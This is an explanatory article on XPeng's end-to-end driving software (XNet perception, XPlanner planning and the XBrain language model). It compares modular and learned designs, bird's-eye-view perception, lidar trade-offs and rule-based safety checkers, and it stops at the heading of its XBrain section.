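# XPeng's end-to-end driving models: XNet, XPlanner and XBrain

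## What XPeng announced, and the terms needed to follow it

XNet, XPlanner and XBrain are three pieces of driver-assistance software made by the Chinese carmaker XPeng. At an event in Beijing on 20 May 2024, the company presented them together as "China's first mass-produced end-to-end model for smart driving" (XPENG, 2024). "Mass-produced" means that the software runs in cars on sale to the public, not only in a test fleet. XNet turns camera images into a picture of the car's surroundings, XPlanner works out the path, and XBrain, according to the company, adds an understanding of signs, special lanes and unfamiliar scenes.

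XPeng, based in Guangzhou, builds electric cars and develops its own driving software. The three models run inside XNGP (XPeng Navigation Guided Pilot), the company's driver-assistance product for motorways, city streets and car parks.

The most important term in XPeng's May 2024 claim is "end-to-end", which means a departure from an older, modular way of building driving software.

### The modular design

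*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical system as a chain of modules that engineers build and tune separately, each passing its result to the next. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h down a city street with one lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped in the car's lane 40 metres ahead, with its hazard lights blinking.

The first module, perception, turns camera images, and on many cars laser and radar readings, into a list of objects, such as a stationary van 40 metres ahead and a car in the opposite lane, 100 metres beyond the van, approaching at 45 km/h. Prediction then estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay where it is, and the oncoming car will draw level with it in eight seconds.

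Planning then turns these forecasts into a path and a speed. In a rule-based planner, engineers write the conditions by hand. For example, the car may pull out only if the obstacle has stood still for some time, the centre line is broken, and the opposite lane will stay free for longer than the pass takes, by a set margin. Passing the van would take about seven seconds and leave one second of margin, which is too little, so the planner outputs a path that ends behind the van. Control, the last module, converts that path into brake pressure and steering angle.

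The arrangement makes faults easier to trace. If the car brakes too late, engineers can check whether perception put the van in the wrong place or planning reacted badly to a correct position. Rules are also easy to change. 42HOW's *In-depth Analysis on the Application of Deep Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of a product manager who wants to raise the minimum gap to the vehicle in front from five metres to ten. This takes a few lines of code in a rule-based system, but a learned model needs costly retraining.

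The problems arise mostly where one module passes its output to the next. When a courier stops to deliver a parcel, the planner receives "van, speed zero", but not the van's hazard lights or the courier walking round the back, unless engineers included those details in the list of outputs. A van queuing at a red light produces the same entry, though the car should wait behind that van and pass the delivery van. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make the general point that engineers tune perception for detection scores only weakly related to good planning, and that the planner works from abstractions that have already lost part of what the sensors recorded.

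The number of rules also grows, because each case needs its own code, and engineers lose track of what they wrote. 42HOW describes a case much like the van example, in which a car starts to overtake a very slow vehicle, another vehicle comes up fast in the lane the car is entering, and the software has to abandon the manoeuvre halfway and still produce a smooth curve back. Despite these problems, 42HOW reported in November 2022 that the industry used deep learning mainly for perception, and that prediction, decision-making and planning still ran mostly on rules.

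### End-to-end, segmented and one-stage designs

An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor input into driving output, without hand-written rules in between. In the narrowest sense, a network takes in a camera image and puts out a steering command. Guan and colleagues call the term "increasingly overloaded" and argue for a broader sense. Many current systems still build an internal map of the scene or a list of objects, and Guan and colleagues count these systems as end-to-end if they learn that structure and training ties it to the final driving task.

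Chinese companies and trade media divide such systems into two kinds. A segmented end-to-end design, also called two-stage, has separate neural networks for perception and planning, joined by an interface. For the van, the first network produces a description of the scene. The second has learned from many recordings of people driving round stopped vehicles, and it outputs the path that such a driver would probably take, without any written condition about margins and centre lines. The hazard lights can influence that path only if the interface carries information about them.

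A one-stage end-to-end design is a single network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor input into a trajectory. Suppose the human driver in a recording went round the van, but the network's path stops behind it. Training measures the gap between the two paths and passes corrections back through every layer, including those that process the image. If blinking lights help to distinguish parked vans from queuing ones, the network can learn to use them without an engineer specifying them.

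If x is the camera images, f is perception and g is planning, then the planned path is g(f(x)). In a segmented design with separately trained networks, engineers first adjust f until f(x) matches scenes that people have labelled, then adjust g until its paths match human driving. One-stage training adjusts f and g together to reduce a single error, the difference between g(f(x)) and the human path.

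Technologists told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an article that KrASIA translated in July 2024, that faults were easier to locate when teams trained planning on the assumption of perfect perception. When the two parts are trained together, a change can make the whole system worse, and the cause is harder to find. According to the market study *End-to-end Autonomous Driving Industry Report, 2024-2025*, one-stage systems perform much better but are extremely expensive to deploy, while segmented systems are cheaper, though still more expensive than software with conventional decision rules.

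Sources apply these labels differently. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has separate parts for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, but organises them all around the planning objective. The market study calls it segmented, while KrASIA likens it to the "One Model" design of Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first is based on the system's parts and the second on its training. In *端到端自动驾驶*, a Chinese-language survey, 计, 牛 and colleagues (2026) use a separate category, "modular end-to-end", for systems that keep their modules but train them against a shared error. Readers can therefore learn little about a system's design just from a company calling it "end-to-end". KrASIA classed XPeng's three-part system as segmented within two months of its launch.

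### Levels, maps and takeovers

Automation levels describe how much responsibility a system carries, not how it is built. At Level 2, or driver assistance, software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road and stay responsible. If a Level 2 car fails to slow for the van, the driver has to brake. A Level 4 car drives without a human ready to take over, within a defined area or set of conditions. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite the robotaxi company Waymo, which began its Level 4 service in Austin, Texas, inside a fixed boundary and then widened that boundary in steps.

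Much marketing language falls between the two. "L2++" is a common label for systems that can handle most of a city journey under supervision, but the driver remains responsible. XPeng's promise of an "L4-level autonomous driving experience" also needs careful reading, because a ride can feel driverless while the driver still has to watch the road. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) places XPeng among the carmakers that sold limited functions first and planned to build up to driverless cars, unlike Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide, which aimed for driverless cars from the start.

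An HD map is a centimetre-accurate map of lanes and road furniture, made in advance and loaded into the car. On the street with the van, it would supply the exact lane width and the type of centre line, leaving less for perception to work out. It would not show the van, and it would be wrong if a road crew had repainted the lanes since the survey. It also helps only on roads that have been mapped. *Highlights of XPeng's 2023 TECH DAY* (Monika, 2023) reports that Li Liyun, then head of XPeng's autonomous driving business, said at the October 2023 event that a "map-free" XNGP no longer depended on where high-precision maps existed or how often they were updated.

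A takeover occurs when the human driver has to, or chooses to, resume control. A driver might take over because the car is passing too close to a van's open door, or because they are tired of waiting behind the van. The first case is evidence about safety, while the second mostly reflects the driver's patience, so a count of takeovers means little without knowing which kind it includes. In May 2024 XPENG reported fewer "passive human takeovers", which presumably means the forced kind, but the company did not define the term.

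### From XNet to the three-part model

XPeng announced the parts over nineteen months. It introduced XNet at its annual Tech Day in Guangzhou on 24 October 2022, a month after announcing XNGP with the launch of its G9 SUV. (The opening line of the English press release misprints the year as 2021.) XPENG (2022) described XNet as perception software in which a neural network replaced complicated hand-made processing of images from several cameras. XPeng announced no comparable network for planning, which matches 42HOW's description of the industry ten days later.

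At the next Tech Day, on 24 October 2023, XPeng showed XNet 2.0 and introduced two new names, XPlanner and XBrain. XPlanner extended XPeng's use of neural networks from perception to planning. At the Beijing Auto Show in April 2024, XPENG (2024) announced that it would put XPlanner in its vehicles but did not mention XBrain. The three-part model followed on 20 May, along with a new version of XPeng's car operating system.

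The company's own English descriptions changed between these events:

| Date | XNet | XPlanner | XBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2022 | "neural network-based perception architecture" | not yet announced | not yet announced |
| 24 October 2023 | XNet 2.0, "next-gen perception architecture" | "neural network-based planning and control system" | "ultimate architecture for full-scenario ADAS" |
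| 20 May 2024 | "neural network" | "planning and control large model" | "large language model" |

ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. In October 2023, XPeng used the name XBrain for its whole driving architecture, which XPENG (2023) described as "supported by" XNet 2.0 and XPlanner. Seven months later, XBrain was a language model alongside those two components, and XPeng's launch announcement did not mention the change. A statement about XBrain from 2023 therefore refers to the complete driving system and is not evidence that the car already used a language model.

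XPeng's 2023 event included a language model called XGPT, which handled voice requests in the cabin and was separate from XBrain. The May 2024 event also featured a cabin model separate from XBrain, developed with Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and the company Zhipu AI. The names have since changed. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reported that by November 2025 XPeng was promoting a model called VLA 2.0 for its cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots.

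### Two mistranslations

English-language coverage of the launch introduces further errors. The Chinese term 大模型 means "large model" and covers any very large neural network, whether or not it handles language. Wei (2024), in *China's Xpeng Debuts End-to-End LLM to Enhance Smart Driving*, called the whole system a "large language model", a term XPeng used only for XBrain.

The more misleading case concerns XPlanner. Chinese engineers use 规控 for planning and control together, a contraction of 规划 ("planning") and 控制 ("control"). But 规 is also the first character of 规则 ("rule"), and Pandaily's *Xpeng Motors Releases China's First Mass-Produced End-to-End LM On-Board* (2024) expands the contraction incorrectly, giving "rule control large model XPlanner". The translated 42HOW article of 2022 switches between "regulation and control" and "guidance and control", 42HOW's *Is Xpeng's AI Advances a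 Game-Changer in Smart Cars?* has "policy and control large model", and Gasgoo's *XPENG launches China's first mass-produced end-to-end large model* shortens the phrase to "control model".

"Rule control" is the most misleading translation of 规控, because it makes XPlanner sound like a hand-written planner, which an end-to-end system is supposed to replace. Since October 2023, XPeng's English material has consistently called XPlanner a neural network for planning and control. The company added to the confusion in May 2024 with a line about training large models "with unlimited rules", which it did not explain. Translating 规控 correctly does not establish whether engineers kept some hand-written rules around the network to check its output.

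## XNet: from camera images to a model of the surroundings

XNet is the neural network that XPeng built to convert flat pictures of the same street, taken by a car's several cameras, into positions and speeds for everything around the car. The software needs the positions in metres and the speeds in metres per second to choose a path.

### From single frames to video

XPeng's earlier software ran a model on each camera's image one frame at a time, and other algorithms then combined the results, as Zheng explained in an article for 42HOW on the October 2022 Tech Day. When a bus overtakes on the left, its front half may appear in the forward camera's image and its rear half in the side camera's. A single-image detector then reports two partial buses at slightly different distances, and other code has to determine whether they are one vehicle. Speed is even harder to estimate, because the software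 has to match the bus across consecutive frames and divide its change in position by the time between them. If the frames are a tenth of a second apart, a half-metre error in position becomes an error of five metres per second in speed.

City streets make both problems worse. XPeng's chief perception engineer told Wang, also in October 2022, that vehicles and pedestrians there are closer together, block one another from view more often and move in more varied ways than on motorways. XPeng therefore dropped the detection network it had used on motorways and built a new one.

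XNet processes images from several cameras and several successive moments together, a change that 42HOW's *Has Xiaopeng's intelligence evolved again?* (2022) compared to replacing slides with a long video. According to 42HOW, a Transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of its input to combine, fuses the images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down representation of the surroundings. For moving objects, XNet outputs position, orientation, size and speed, which XPeng called "4D" information because it adds time to the three dimensions of space. For the fixed scene, it outputs lane lines, road edges and stop lines.

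Zheng also lists predicted trajectories among XNet's outputs. That probably overstates what ran in the cars, since Zhu reported six months later in *XNGP* (2023) that XPeng's prediction stage still used hand-written logic.

### How a network builds a bird's-eye view

XPeng said that XNet uses a Transformer but did not describe its layers or publish its accuracy. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a research system that shows how such a network can work. The paper appeared seven months before XPeng introduced XNet in the same year. BEVFormer is now dated, and XPeng has not said that XNet follows its design.

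BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into 200 × 200 square cells, each 0.512 metres wide, so the grid reaches 51.2 metres in every direction. The delivery van from the earlier example, 40 metres ahead, is 78 cells in front of the car. Each cell starts with a "query", a list of 256 numbers that the network learns in training. The network then adds information from the images to this query.

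To find the relevant part of each image, the software calculates where a point in the cell would appear in each camera's picture:

d · (u, v, 1) = T · (X, Y, Z, 1)

Each bracket stands for a column of numbers. X, Y and Z give the point's position in metres relative to the car, u and v give its pixel coordinates, and d is its distance from the camera along the viewing direction. T is a three-by-four table of numbers that encodes the camera's position, the direction it points and how strongly its lens magnifies.

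Suppose a forward-facing camera is 1.5 metres above the road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image centre at pixel (800, 450). A point on the van is 40 metres ahead, one metre to the left and one metre above the road. It appears 1,000 × 1/40 = 25 pixels left of the centre and 1,000 × 0.5/40 = 12.5 pixels below it, at (775, 462.5). A point 80 metres ahead, two metres to the left and half a metre above the road lands on the same pixel. The basic difficulty of measuring distance with cameras is that the formula gives the same pixel for every point along a line from the camera, so the pixel alone doesn't show how far away the point is.

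BEVFormer works from the cell to the image, which is the direction in which the formula gives a single answer. A cell in a top-down grid has no height, so the software places four points in it, one above another, and projects each into the cameras that cover it. The network then samples image features, lists of numbers that earlier layers have computed for each patch of the picture, at several positions around each projected point. Leaving out some learned scaling, the information it adds to the cell is:

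(1/N) · Σ a · F(pixel + offset)

N is the number of cameras that cover the cell, F stands for the image features, and the sum runs over those cameras, the four heights and the sampled positions. The network computes the weights a and the offsets from the cell's query. This weighted selection is called attention, and training adjusts it so that a patch showing the van's rear edge can get much more weight than a patch of sky.

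The cells at 40 and 80 metres both still receive features from pixel (775, 462.5). To place the van in the correct cell, the network has to learn to use other evidence, such as the van's apparent size and the point where its wheels meet the road.

BEVFormer also uses evidence from earlier frames. It keeps the previous grid, shifts it to account for the car's own movement, and combines it with the new one using the same kind of attention. At 36 km/h, the car moves five metres, or about ten cells, in half a second. After the shift, the stationary van occupies the same cells in both grids, while a car approaching at 45 km/h has moved by about twelve cells, which reveals its speed. The older grid also retains evidence of a pedestrian who has just stepped behind the van.

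Li and colleagues tested BEVFormer on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings made with six cameras. Adding past frames cut the average error in its speed estimates from 0.84 to 0.38 metres per second. The version with past frames also found over six percentage points more of the objects that were less than 40% visible. These results support XPeng's reasons for moving to video, although Li and colleagues did not test XNet. BEVFormer was also slow, at 1.7 frames per second on a data-centre processor, and its grid would not have reached the oncoming car that starts 140 metres away in the van example.

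Newer research adds BEV perception to much larger models. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, adds a BEV network to a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. Training only the BEV network gave a score of 35.6 out of 100 for object detection on nuScenes, compared with 41.9 for a dedicated BEV system with the same image encoder. Training the BEV network and the vision-language model together raised the score to 44.0. A model can therefore describe a street well in words even if its internal features don't give accurate positions. Adapting to new conditions also remains difficult. When trained only on nuScenes, the BEV network lost more than half its overall detection score on a second dataset with eight cameras and different labelling.

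### Training data, labels and chips

XPeng collected its training data from customers' cars. Nearly 100,000 of them could upload recordings, and XPeng had set more than 300 triggers, conditions that mark a scene as worth sending. Zheng reports that the company used a game engine to generate artificial examples of very rare scenes. XPeng trained XNet on 500,000 to one million short clips containing billions of moving objects, according to 42HOW. That is at least a thousand objects per clip, so XPeng was presumably counting the same object again in each frame.

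Each of those objects needs a label with its correct position, and the network needs a great deal of computing to learn from them. XPENG gave three figures for its progress in October 2022:

| Step | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the training data | 2,000 person-years | 16.7 days | about 44,000 |
| Training a model | 276 days | 11 hours | 602 |
| Load on one Orin-X chip | 122% | 9% | 13.6 |

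XPeng quoted a 45,000-fold gain from automatic labelling. This is close to the 43,700 obtained by dividing 730,000 days of human work (2,000 people working 365 days each) by 16.7 days of automatic labelling. The figure therefore compares days of human work with elapsed days on an unstated number of machines. For a team of 2,000 people, the elapsed time would fall from a year to 16.7 days, a factor of 22. Zheng repeats XPeng's view that the automatic labels were also far better than manual ones, but gives no error rate. Label quality matters because a network trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce the mistakes.

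The gain in training speed came from Fuyao, a computing centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. XPeng announced the centre, which runs on Alibaba Cloud's platform, in August 2022 and put its capacity at 600 PFLOPS, or 600 million billion calculations per second. The company did not say what hardware the 276-day figure was based on, so the 602-fold gain may be due almost entirely to using a much larger machine.

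XPeng's G9 carried two Orin-X chips, Nvidia's processor for cars, with a combined capacity of 508 trillion operations per second (TOPS). XNet would not have fitted on one chip at 122% of its capacity, but at 9% it used about 23 TOPS, leaving room for the rest of the driving software. In April 2023 Zhu gave the load as 4.5% of both chips, which is also about 23 TOPS, so the lower percentage does not reflect a further reduction.

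XPeng did not disclose whether XNet lost accuracy when engineers shrank it, though such losses are common. In one BEVFormer experiment, Li and colleagues simplified the network, which cut the time for its bird's-eye-view stage from 130 milliseconds to 7 but lowered the overall detection score from 51.7 to 47.8.

### Geometry before meaning

Zhu reports that in spring 2023 Wu Xinzhou, then XPeng's vice president for autonomous driving, said XNet had completed the geometry of the fixed scene, meaning the size and relative position of the ground, guardrails, traffic lights, trees and buildings. XPeng was still working on what the parts of the scene mean for driving, such as the fact that a car cannot pass through a guardrail, that it should slow down for a zebra crossing, or that an arrow assigns a lane to left turns.

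On the street with the van, geometry gives the width of the gap beside it. If the gap is wide enough but lies across a zebra crossing, the car also has to interpret the stripes. During a test drive on 31 March 2023, a car using XNet already responded to traffic lights and drove straight across junctions that had no lane lines. Wu expected that after another six months of work, driving without HD maps would feel very similar to driving with them. A year later, XPeng credited XBrain with reading signs and special lanes.

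### XNet 2.0 and the occupancy network

According to Monika, XNet 2.0, from October 2023, combined dynamic BEV for moving objects, static BEV for lanes and other fixed elements, and an occupancy network. An occupancy network divides space into cells and predicts which are filled, whatever the object is.

It addresses a weakness of detectors, which look for categories from a fixed list and usually draw a box around each object. If the courier has left the van's rear door open and stacked parcels on the road, the parcels may not belong to any category on the list, and the door may stick out of the van's box. An occupancy network can mark the cells that the door and parcels fill. But filled cells alone don't show whether a van is parked or moving, so the planner still needs the other two parts.

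Filling these cells from camera images again depends on distance. XPeng has not disclosed its method for this, but *Qwen-Drive-1.0* estimates the probability of each of a series of distances for every pixel. For pixel (775, 462.5), the network might assign a probability of 0.8 to 40 metres and 0.05 to 80 metres. It multiplies the pixel's image features by these probabilities before adding them to the cells, so the cell at 40 metres receives sixteen times as much from that pixel as the one at 80. Later layers then predict whether each cell is occupied and, if so, by what kind of object.

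In May 2024 XPENG said that its "2K" occupancy network used more than two million "grids", covered an area equivalent to 1.8 football fields, and could identify over 50 types of object. The size of each grid cell depends on how many layers of height the grid has, which these figures do not include. A standard pitch measures 105 × 68 metres, so 1.8 pitches cover about 12,850 square metres. If two million cells lie in a single layer over that area, each is about 8 centimetres wide. If they are divided among 20 layers, each layer has 100,000 cells, each about 36 centimetres wide. A bollard 12 centimetres across would be wider than a cell in the single-layer grid but only a third as wide as a cell in the 20-layer grid.

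XPeng's grid has about three times as many cells as the grids in the research datasets behind *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, which measure 200 × 200 × 16 (640,000 cells), with cells 40 or 50 centimetres wide. If XPeng's grid has a similar number of layers, its cells are only slightly smaller.

The shape of the area is also unclear. A square of 12,850 square metres would reach only 57 metres from the car in each direction, but Wu had quoted a range of over 100 metres for XNet in 2023. The area is probably a long strip, unless the occupancy network had a shorter range than the rest of XNet. All About Industries, a trade publication, reported the 1.8 football fields as a width. XPeng did not explain "2K" either. The name may come from screens sold under that label, which often have 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or 2.07 million.

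XPeng's descriptions of the network also changed. In April 2024 it said the two million grids identified both moving and static obstacles, but in its May announcement it mentioned only static ones. Its claims about time are harder to reconcile. The company promoted XNet's "4D" output in 2022 and credited XNet 2.0 with "spatial and temporal understanding" in 2023. According to Lei Tech, XPeng's Liu Xianming presented a new driving model in August 2026 whose main advance was to include time "for the first time". Both accounts can be true if Liu meant only the newer line of models, which is separate from XNet.

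The bird's-eye view has remained in use through these changes. In 2026 XPENG described X-Mind, a research framework in which the model draws a simplified top-down sketch of the scene as a step in its reasoning.

### Replacing HD maps

XNet's first purpose was to reduce the need for HD maps. Zhu explains that in earlier Chinese systems, hand-written logic compared the stitched camera view with a stored map, and the map kept the car on course. XNet works out lane lines, road edges and stop lines as the car drives, and this static output offers an alternative to the stored map. In 2022 Wu said this amounted to generating a high-precision map in real time.

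A live map does not go out of date, but it covers only what the cameras can see, while a stored map also includes lanes hidden behind a lorry or round the next bend. In April 2023, Wu said that XNet let XPeng break free of HD maps "or at least reduce our dependence on them". The company then planned to check and complete HD maps only for busy areas and rely on XNet between them. The "map-free" version of XNGP followed that October.

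### Replacing lidar

Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance, which a camera's pixels leave ambiguous. XPeng had not announced any plan to drop lidar when it introduced XNet. The G9 had two lidar units and five radars, and Wang described the company's long-term strategy as "vision-based, assisted by lidar".

By May 2024, XPeng was claiming that XNet gave its cars capabilities "comparable to LiDARs" through vision alone. All About Industries reported that the company had confirmed its move away from lidar. The P7+ saloon, launched in late 2024, had no lidar. XPeng's technology glossary lists radar and ultrasonic sensors alongside the cameras in its "AI Hawkeye" system, so the company uses "pure vision" to mean driving without lidar, although reports often call such cars camera-only.

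Yuan Tingting, the head of XPeng's robotaxi business, said in 2025 that removing lidar simplified the computation and cut response time almost in half, according to a post quoted by 何 and 焦 (2026) in *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案*. At 36 km/h, a car that responds a tenth of a second sooner travels one metre less before responding. But the quoted statement gives no absolute response times, so the actual benefit is unknown.

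何 and 焦 also spoke to people familiar with XPeng's humanoid robot, which also uses cameras without lidar. These sources said lidar was expensive, its data often conflicted with other sensors' data, and aligning many sensors becomes harder in mass production. According to the journalists, the most important reason for omitting lidar was that a camera-only design lets a model improve faster as its data grows. These reasons probably apply to cars too, though the sources were talking about the robot.

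Conflicting data can also be a reason to use lidar. If lidar registers an obstacle and the cameras do not, one of them is wrong, and the software can respond to the disagreement by slowing the car. A car without lidar avoids this conflict but lacks the independent measurement. Radar can partly replace it, though usually with much less detail.

The cost argument against lidar has weakened. 电科技网's *激光雷达不是护城河* (2026), a self-published commentary, puts the average price of Hesai's lidar units at about 1,441 yuan in early 2026. Two units at that price would cost less than 1% of the price of a 300,000-yuan car, which is roughly the G9's price class at launch.

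In public research, lidar has been more accurate than cameras. Li and colleagues compared the camera-based BEVFormer with a lidar system on recordings from Waymo, and the average error in a vehicle's position was 0.68 metres with cameras and 0.14 with lidar. When a car passes close to a van's open door, a difference of half a metre can determine whether it hits the door. These figures date from 2022, and XPeng had far more training data, so they do not measure the gap between XNet and lidar. XPeng claims comparable ability and could have closed much of that gap, but its May 2024 announcement gave no distance error, no results for darkness or rain, and no comparison with a lidar model.

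Lidar can also help train models for cars that do not carry it. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* takes only images as input, but some of the occupancy labels in its training data come from lidar scans. XPeng has not disclosed whether it trained XNet's occupancy network the same way, perhaps with recordings from its older lidar-equipped cars.

The company has kept to its decision, and its 2026 robotaxi also uses a pure vision system, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*. In June 2026, rumours spread online that a new Chinese safety standard would require lidar on Level 4 cars. XPeng vice president Yu Tao replied that the document did not contain the word "lidar", as Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) reported. According to 快科技's *L4必须加激光雷达！小鹏副总裁：新国标连激光雷达这个词都没提* (2026), Yu explained that the standard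 sets safety results, such as reliably recognising obstacles and coping with degraded equipment, and lets manufacturers choose the sensors. A car without lidar may therefore qualify if it meets those requirements.

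## XPlanner and XBrain: choosing a path and reading the scene

XPlanner turns XNet's description of the street into a path and a speed. XPeng has not published XPlanner's architecture or training objective, but general planning methods are well known, and they show what a carmaker gains and loses by replacing hand-written planning with a neural network.

### Planning with a cost function

Hand-written planners don't have to rely on yes-or-no conditions alone. Many generate a set of candidate paths, calculate a penalty for each, known as its cost, and choose the path with the lowest. A simple cost function for the street with the van would be:

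J = D + w · S²

D is the delay in seconds. S is how many seconds the safety margin before the oncoming car arrives falls short of a target, here three seconds. Engineers set the weight w by hand to determine how much delay the planner adds to avoid a tight gap. Real planners also have terms for hard braking, sharp steering and many other factors.

Passing the van at once leaves a margin of one second, two seconds less than the target. Letting the oncoming car through first adds about eight seconds.

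| Path | Delay D | Shortfall S | Cost if w = 5 | Cost if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van at once | 0 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Wait for the oncoming car, then pass | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay behind until the van leaves | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The car waits for the oncoming car if the weight is 5 and pulls out into the narrow gap if it is 1. Engineers can see why from the two terms and can change the behaviour by adjusting the weight, but the same weight then applies on every other street.

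The function also includes only the factors engineers thought of. If the opposite lane is empty, passing gets a penalty of 0 and waiting gets perhaps 20, so this planner would also overtake a van queuing at a red light. Engineers can add a penalty for that, but each addition can interfere with earlier ones. According to KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, Lang Xianpeng, who ran driver-assistance development at Li Auto, said that in early 2024 his team often changed a rule to fix one case and broke another.

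### Planning learned from drivers

Imitation learning replaces the hand-set weights with recordings of human driving. Training reduces the average squared distance between the network's path and the driver's:

L = (1/T) · Σ |p(t) − h(t)|²

Here p(t) is the planned position at moment t, h(t) is the driver's position, and T is the number of moments compared. Suppose the driver brakes gently for the van and has moved 9, 16 and 21 metres after one, two and three seconds. The network's path continues at 36 km/h, which gives 10, 20 and 30 metres. The errors are 1, 4 and 9 metres, so the loss is (1 + 16 + 81)/3, or about 33. Training lowers the loss across a very large set of recordings, without anyone having to decide how much a second of delay should count.

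This simple loss is known to work badly when drivers make different choices in the same situation. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass the van and half wait. After four seconds, those who pass are 40 metres ahead and three metres to the left, while those who wait are 24 metres ahead in their own lane. The single path with the lowest average loss goes through the midpoint, 32 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the left. No driver chose that path, and it points the car at the van's rear corner. Designers therefore often make the network output several paths, with a probability for each.

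Staying close to the human path doesn't guarantee safety either. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Tsinghua University and Li Auto, compared planners on the nuScenes recordings. Its language-model system planned paths that were on average 0.40 metres from the human ones, close to the 0.37 metres of VAD, a learned planner without a language model. But the language-model system's collision rate was 0.27%, against 0.14% for VAD.

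A network also copies drivers' bad habits. KrASIA reported that Li Auto judged only 3% of its 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, to be good enough drivers to serve as examples. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* points out that imitation eventually reaches its limits even with many recordings of good drivers.

Some methods combine the two approaches. Tian and colleagues mention research systems that learn a cost map, a grid of penalties for each place the car could go. Engineers can inspect this map more easily than a bare trajectory. XPeng has not said whether XPlanner uses imitation, learned costs or another method.

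### What XPeng disclosed about XPlanner

According to Monika, XPeng first showed XPlanner in October 2023 as a neural network that could "analyze motives over minutes" and adapt the path to changing conditions. XPeng's *Racing into the AI era with AI-enabled cutting-edge products* (2024) called it the industry's first large model for planning and control. In May 2024 XPeng compared it to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, and said it trained continually on vast amounts of data.

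XPeng said it delivered improvements through software updates, so continual training probably doesn't mean that the network in a customer's car changes as the car drives.

The reference to minutes is harder to interpret. Driving planners usually plan a path only a few seconds ahead. At 36 km/h a car covers 600 metres in a minute, far beyond the roughly 100 metres Wu Xinzhou had quoted as XNet's range, so XPlanner could not have planned a detailed path that far ahead from camera images. The phrase more plausibly refers to memory. After a minute behind the van, the software could have detected that the traffic light turned green and the van didn't move, which suggests the van was parked. A car that continues at that speed after first detecting the van from 100 metres away has only ten seconds to gather this evidence.

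### Wu's objection and the company's reversal

In spring 2023, half a year before XPeng showed its neural planner, XPlanner, Wu said that prediction would move to a neural network but planning and control would keep their hand-written logic. He argued that control had to be explainable and that neural networks were black boxes. Zhu reported that Wu had told his team not to use deep learning, for the time being, on problems that mathematics could solve, and that Wu did not expect to consider a neural planner "for a long time".

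If a car pulls out into a narrow gap, an engineer may be able to trace the mistake to one weight in the cost function and raise it from 1 to 5. A neural network has no single number that accounts for the mistake, and retraining it may change how the car behaves in other situations.

Li Liyun, who led XPeng's autonomous driving after Wu, later said the company's end-to-end work began in April 2023, within weeks of Wu's statement. Both accounts can be true, because XPeng may have run a research project on end-to-end driving while its production team worked on something else, as Li Auto did. XPeng's chairman and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, travelled to the United States that April to study large models. In a May 2024 interview, he recalled that nobody knew at the time how to put them into practice, according to Wallstreetcn's *He Xiaopeng discusses large-scale model transformation in intelligent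 driving* (2024). The work that began in April was therefore probably exploratory.

Wu left for the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2023, two months before XPeng presented XPlanner. The available evidence suggests that he left for reasons other than losing an argument about the planner. In a 2026 interview for 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?*, Wu said that he first spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in August or September 2022, and that family reasons and the career opportunity drew him back to the United States. That conversation took place more than six months before Wu's remarks about neural planners. (The machine-translated article calls Wu "Danny Shapiro" in places.)

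Wu has since come to support learned planning. In *NVIDIA DRIVE Full-Stack Autonomous Vehicle Software Rolls Out* (2025), Wu promoted software that learns from human driving and directly controls the vehicle without predefined rules.

### The "brake" and the "gatekeeper"

XPeng came closest to answering Wu's objection in He Xiaopeng's interview. He said a wrong answer from a chatbot does little harm, but a driving model needs a "brake" and a "gatekeeper" to keep passengers safe when it makes a mistake. XPeng had modified its previous generation of driving software to fill that role. In his view, a company without the older software could not use a large model for driving.

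The hand-written rules therefore stayed in the car in a new role. XPeng has not disclosed which rules remained, how often they overrode the network or what the car did when they did. In the van example, a checker might require a margin of at least two seconds. If the network's path passes the van with one second to spare, the checker rejects it and substitutes one that ends behind the van. Gentle braking from 36 km/h takes about 25 metres, so if the car is 40 metres from the van, the checker has about a second and a half to do this before the car needs to brake harder.

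This arrangement only partly addresses Wu's concern, because engineers can explain why the checker rejected a path but not why the network proposed it. The checker's limits are also hard to set. Strict limits would bring back the cautious driving of the old software, and loose ones would let more mistakes through. If the checker relies on the same perception as the planner, neither can react to a pedestrian whom XNet misses.

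Other companies have described their checks in slightly more detail. Lang said that Li Auto used simple rules to block extreme commands, such as turning the steering wheel by 180 degrees. By his count, Li Auto's software shrank from about two million lines of code in the version with maps to 1.2 million without them and 200,000 in the end-to-end version. Even Wu's present employer, NVIDIA, runs a classical safety system alongside its end-to-end driving software.

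The puzzling phrase "unlimited rules" in XPeng's launch announcement may refer to learned behaviour. In his interview, He Xiaopeng used "rules" for the patterns that a model derives from data, and said that these could outnumber human-written rules by 10,000 or even a million to one.

### What XPeng said about XBrain

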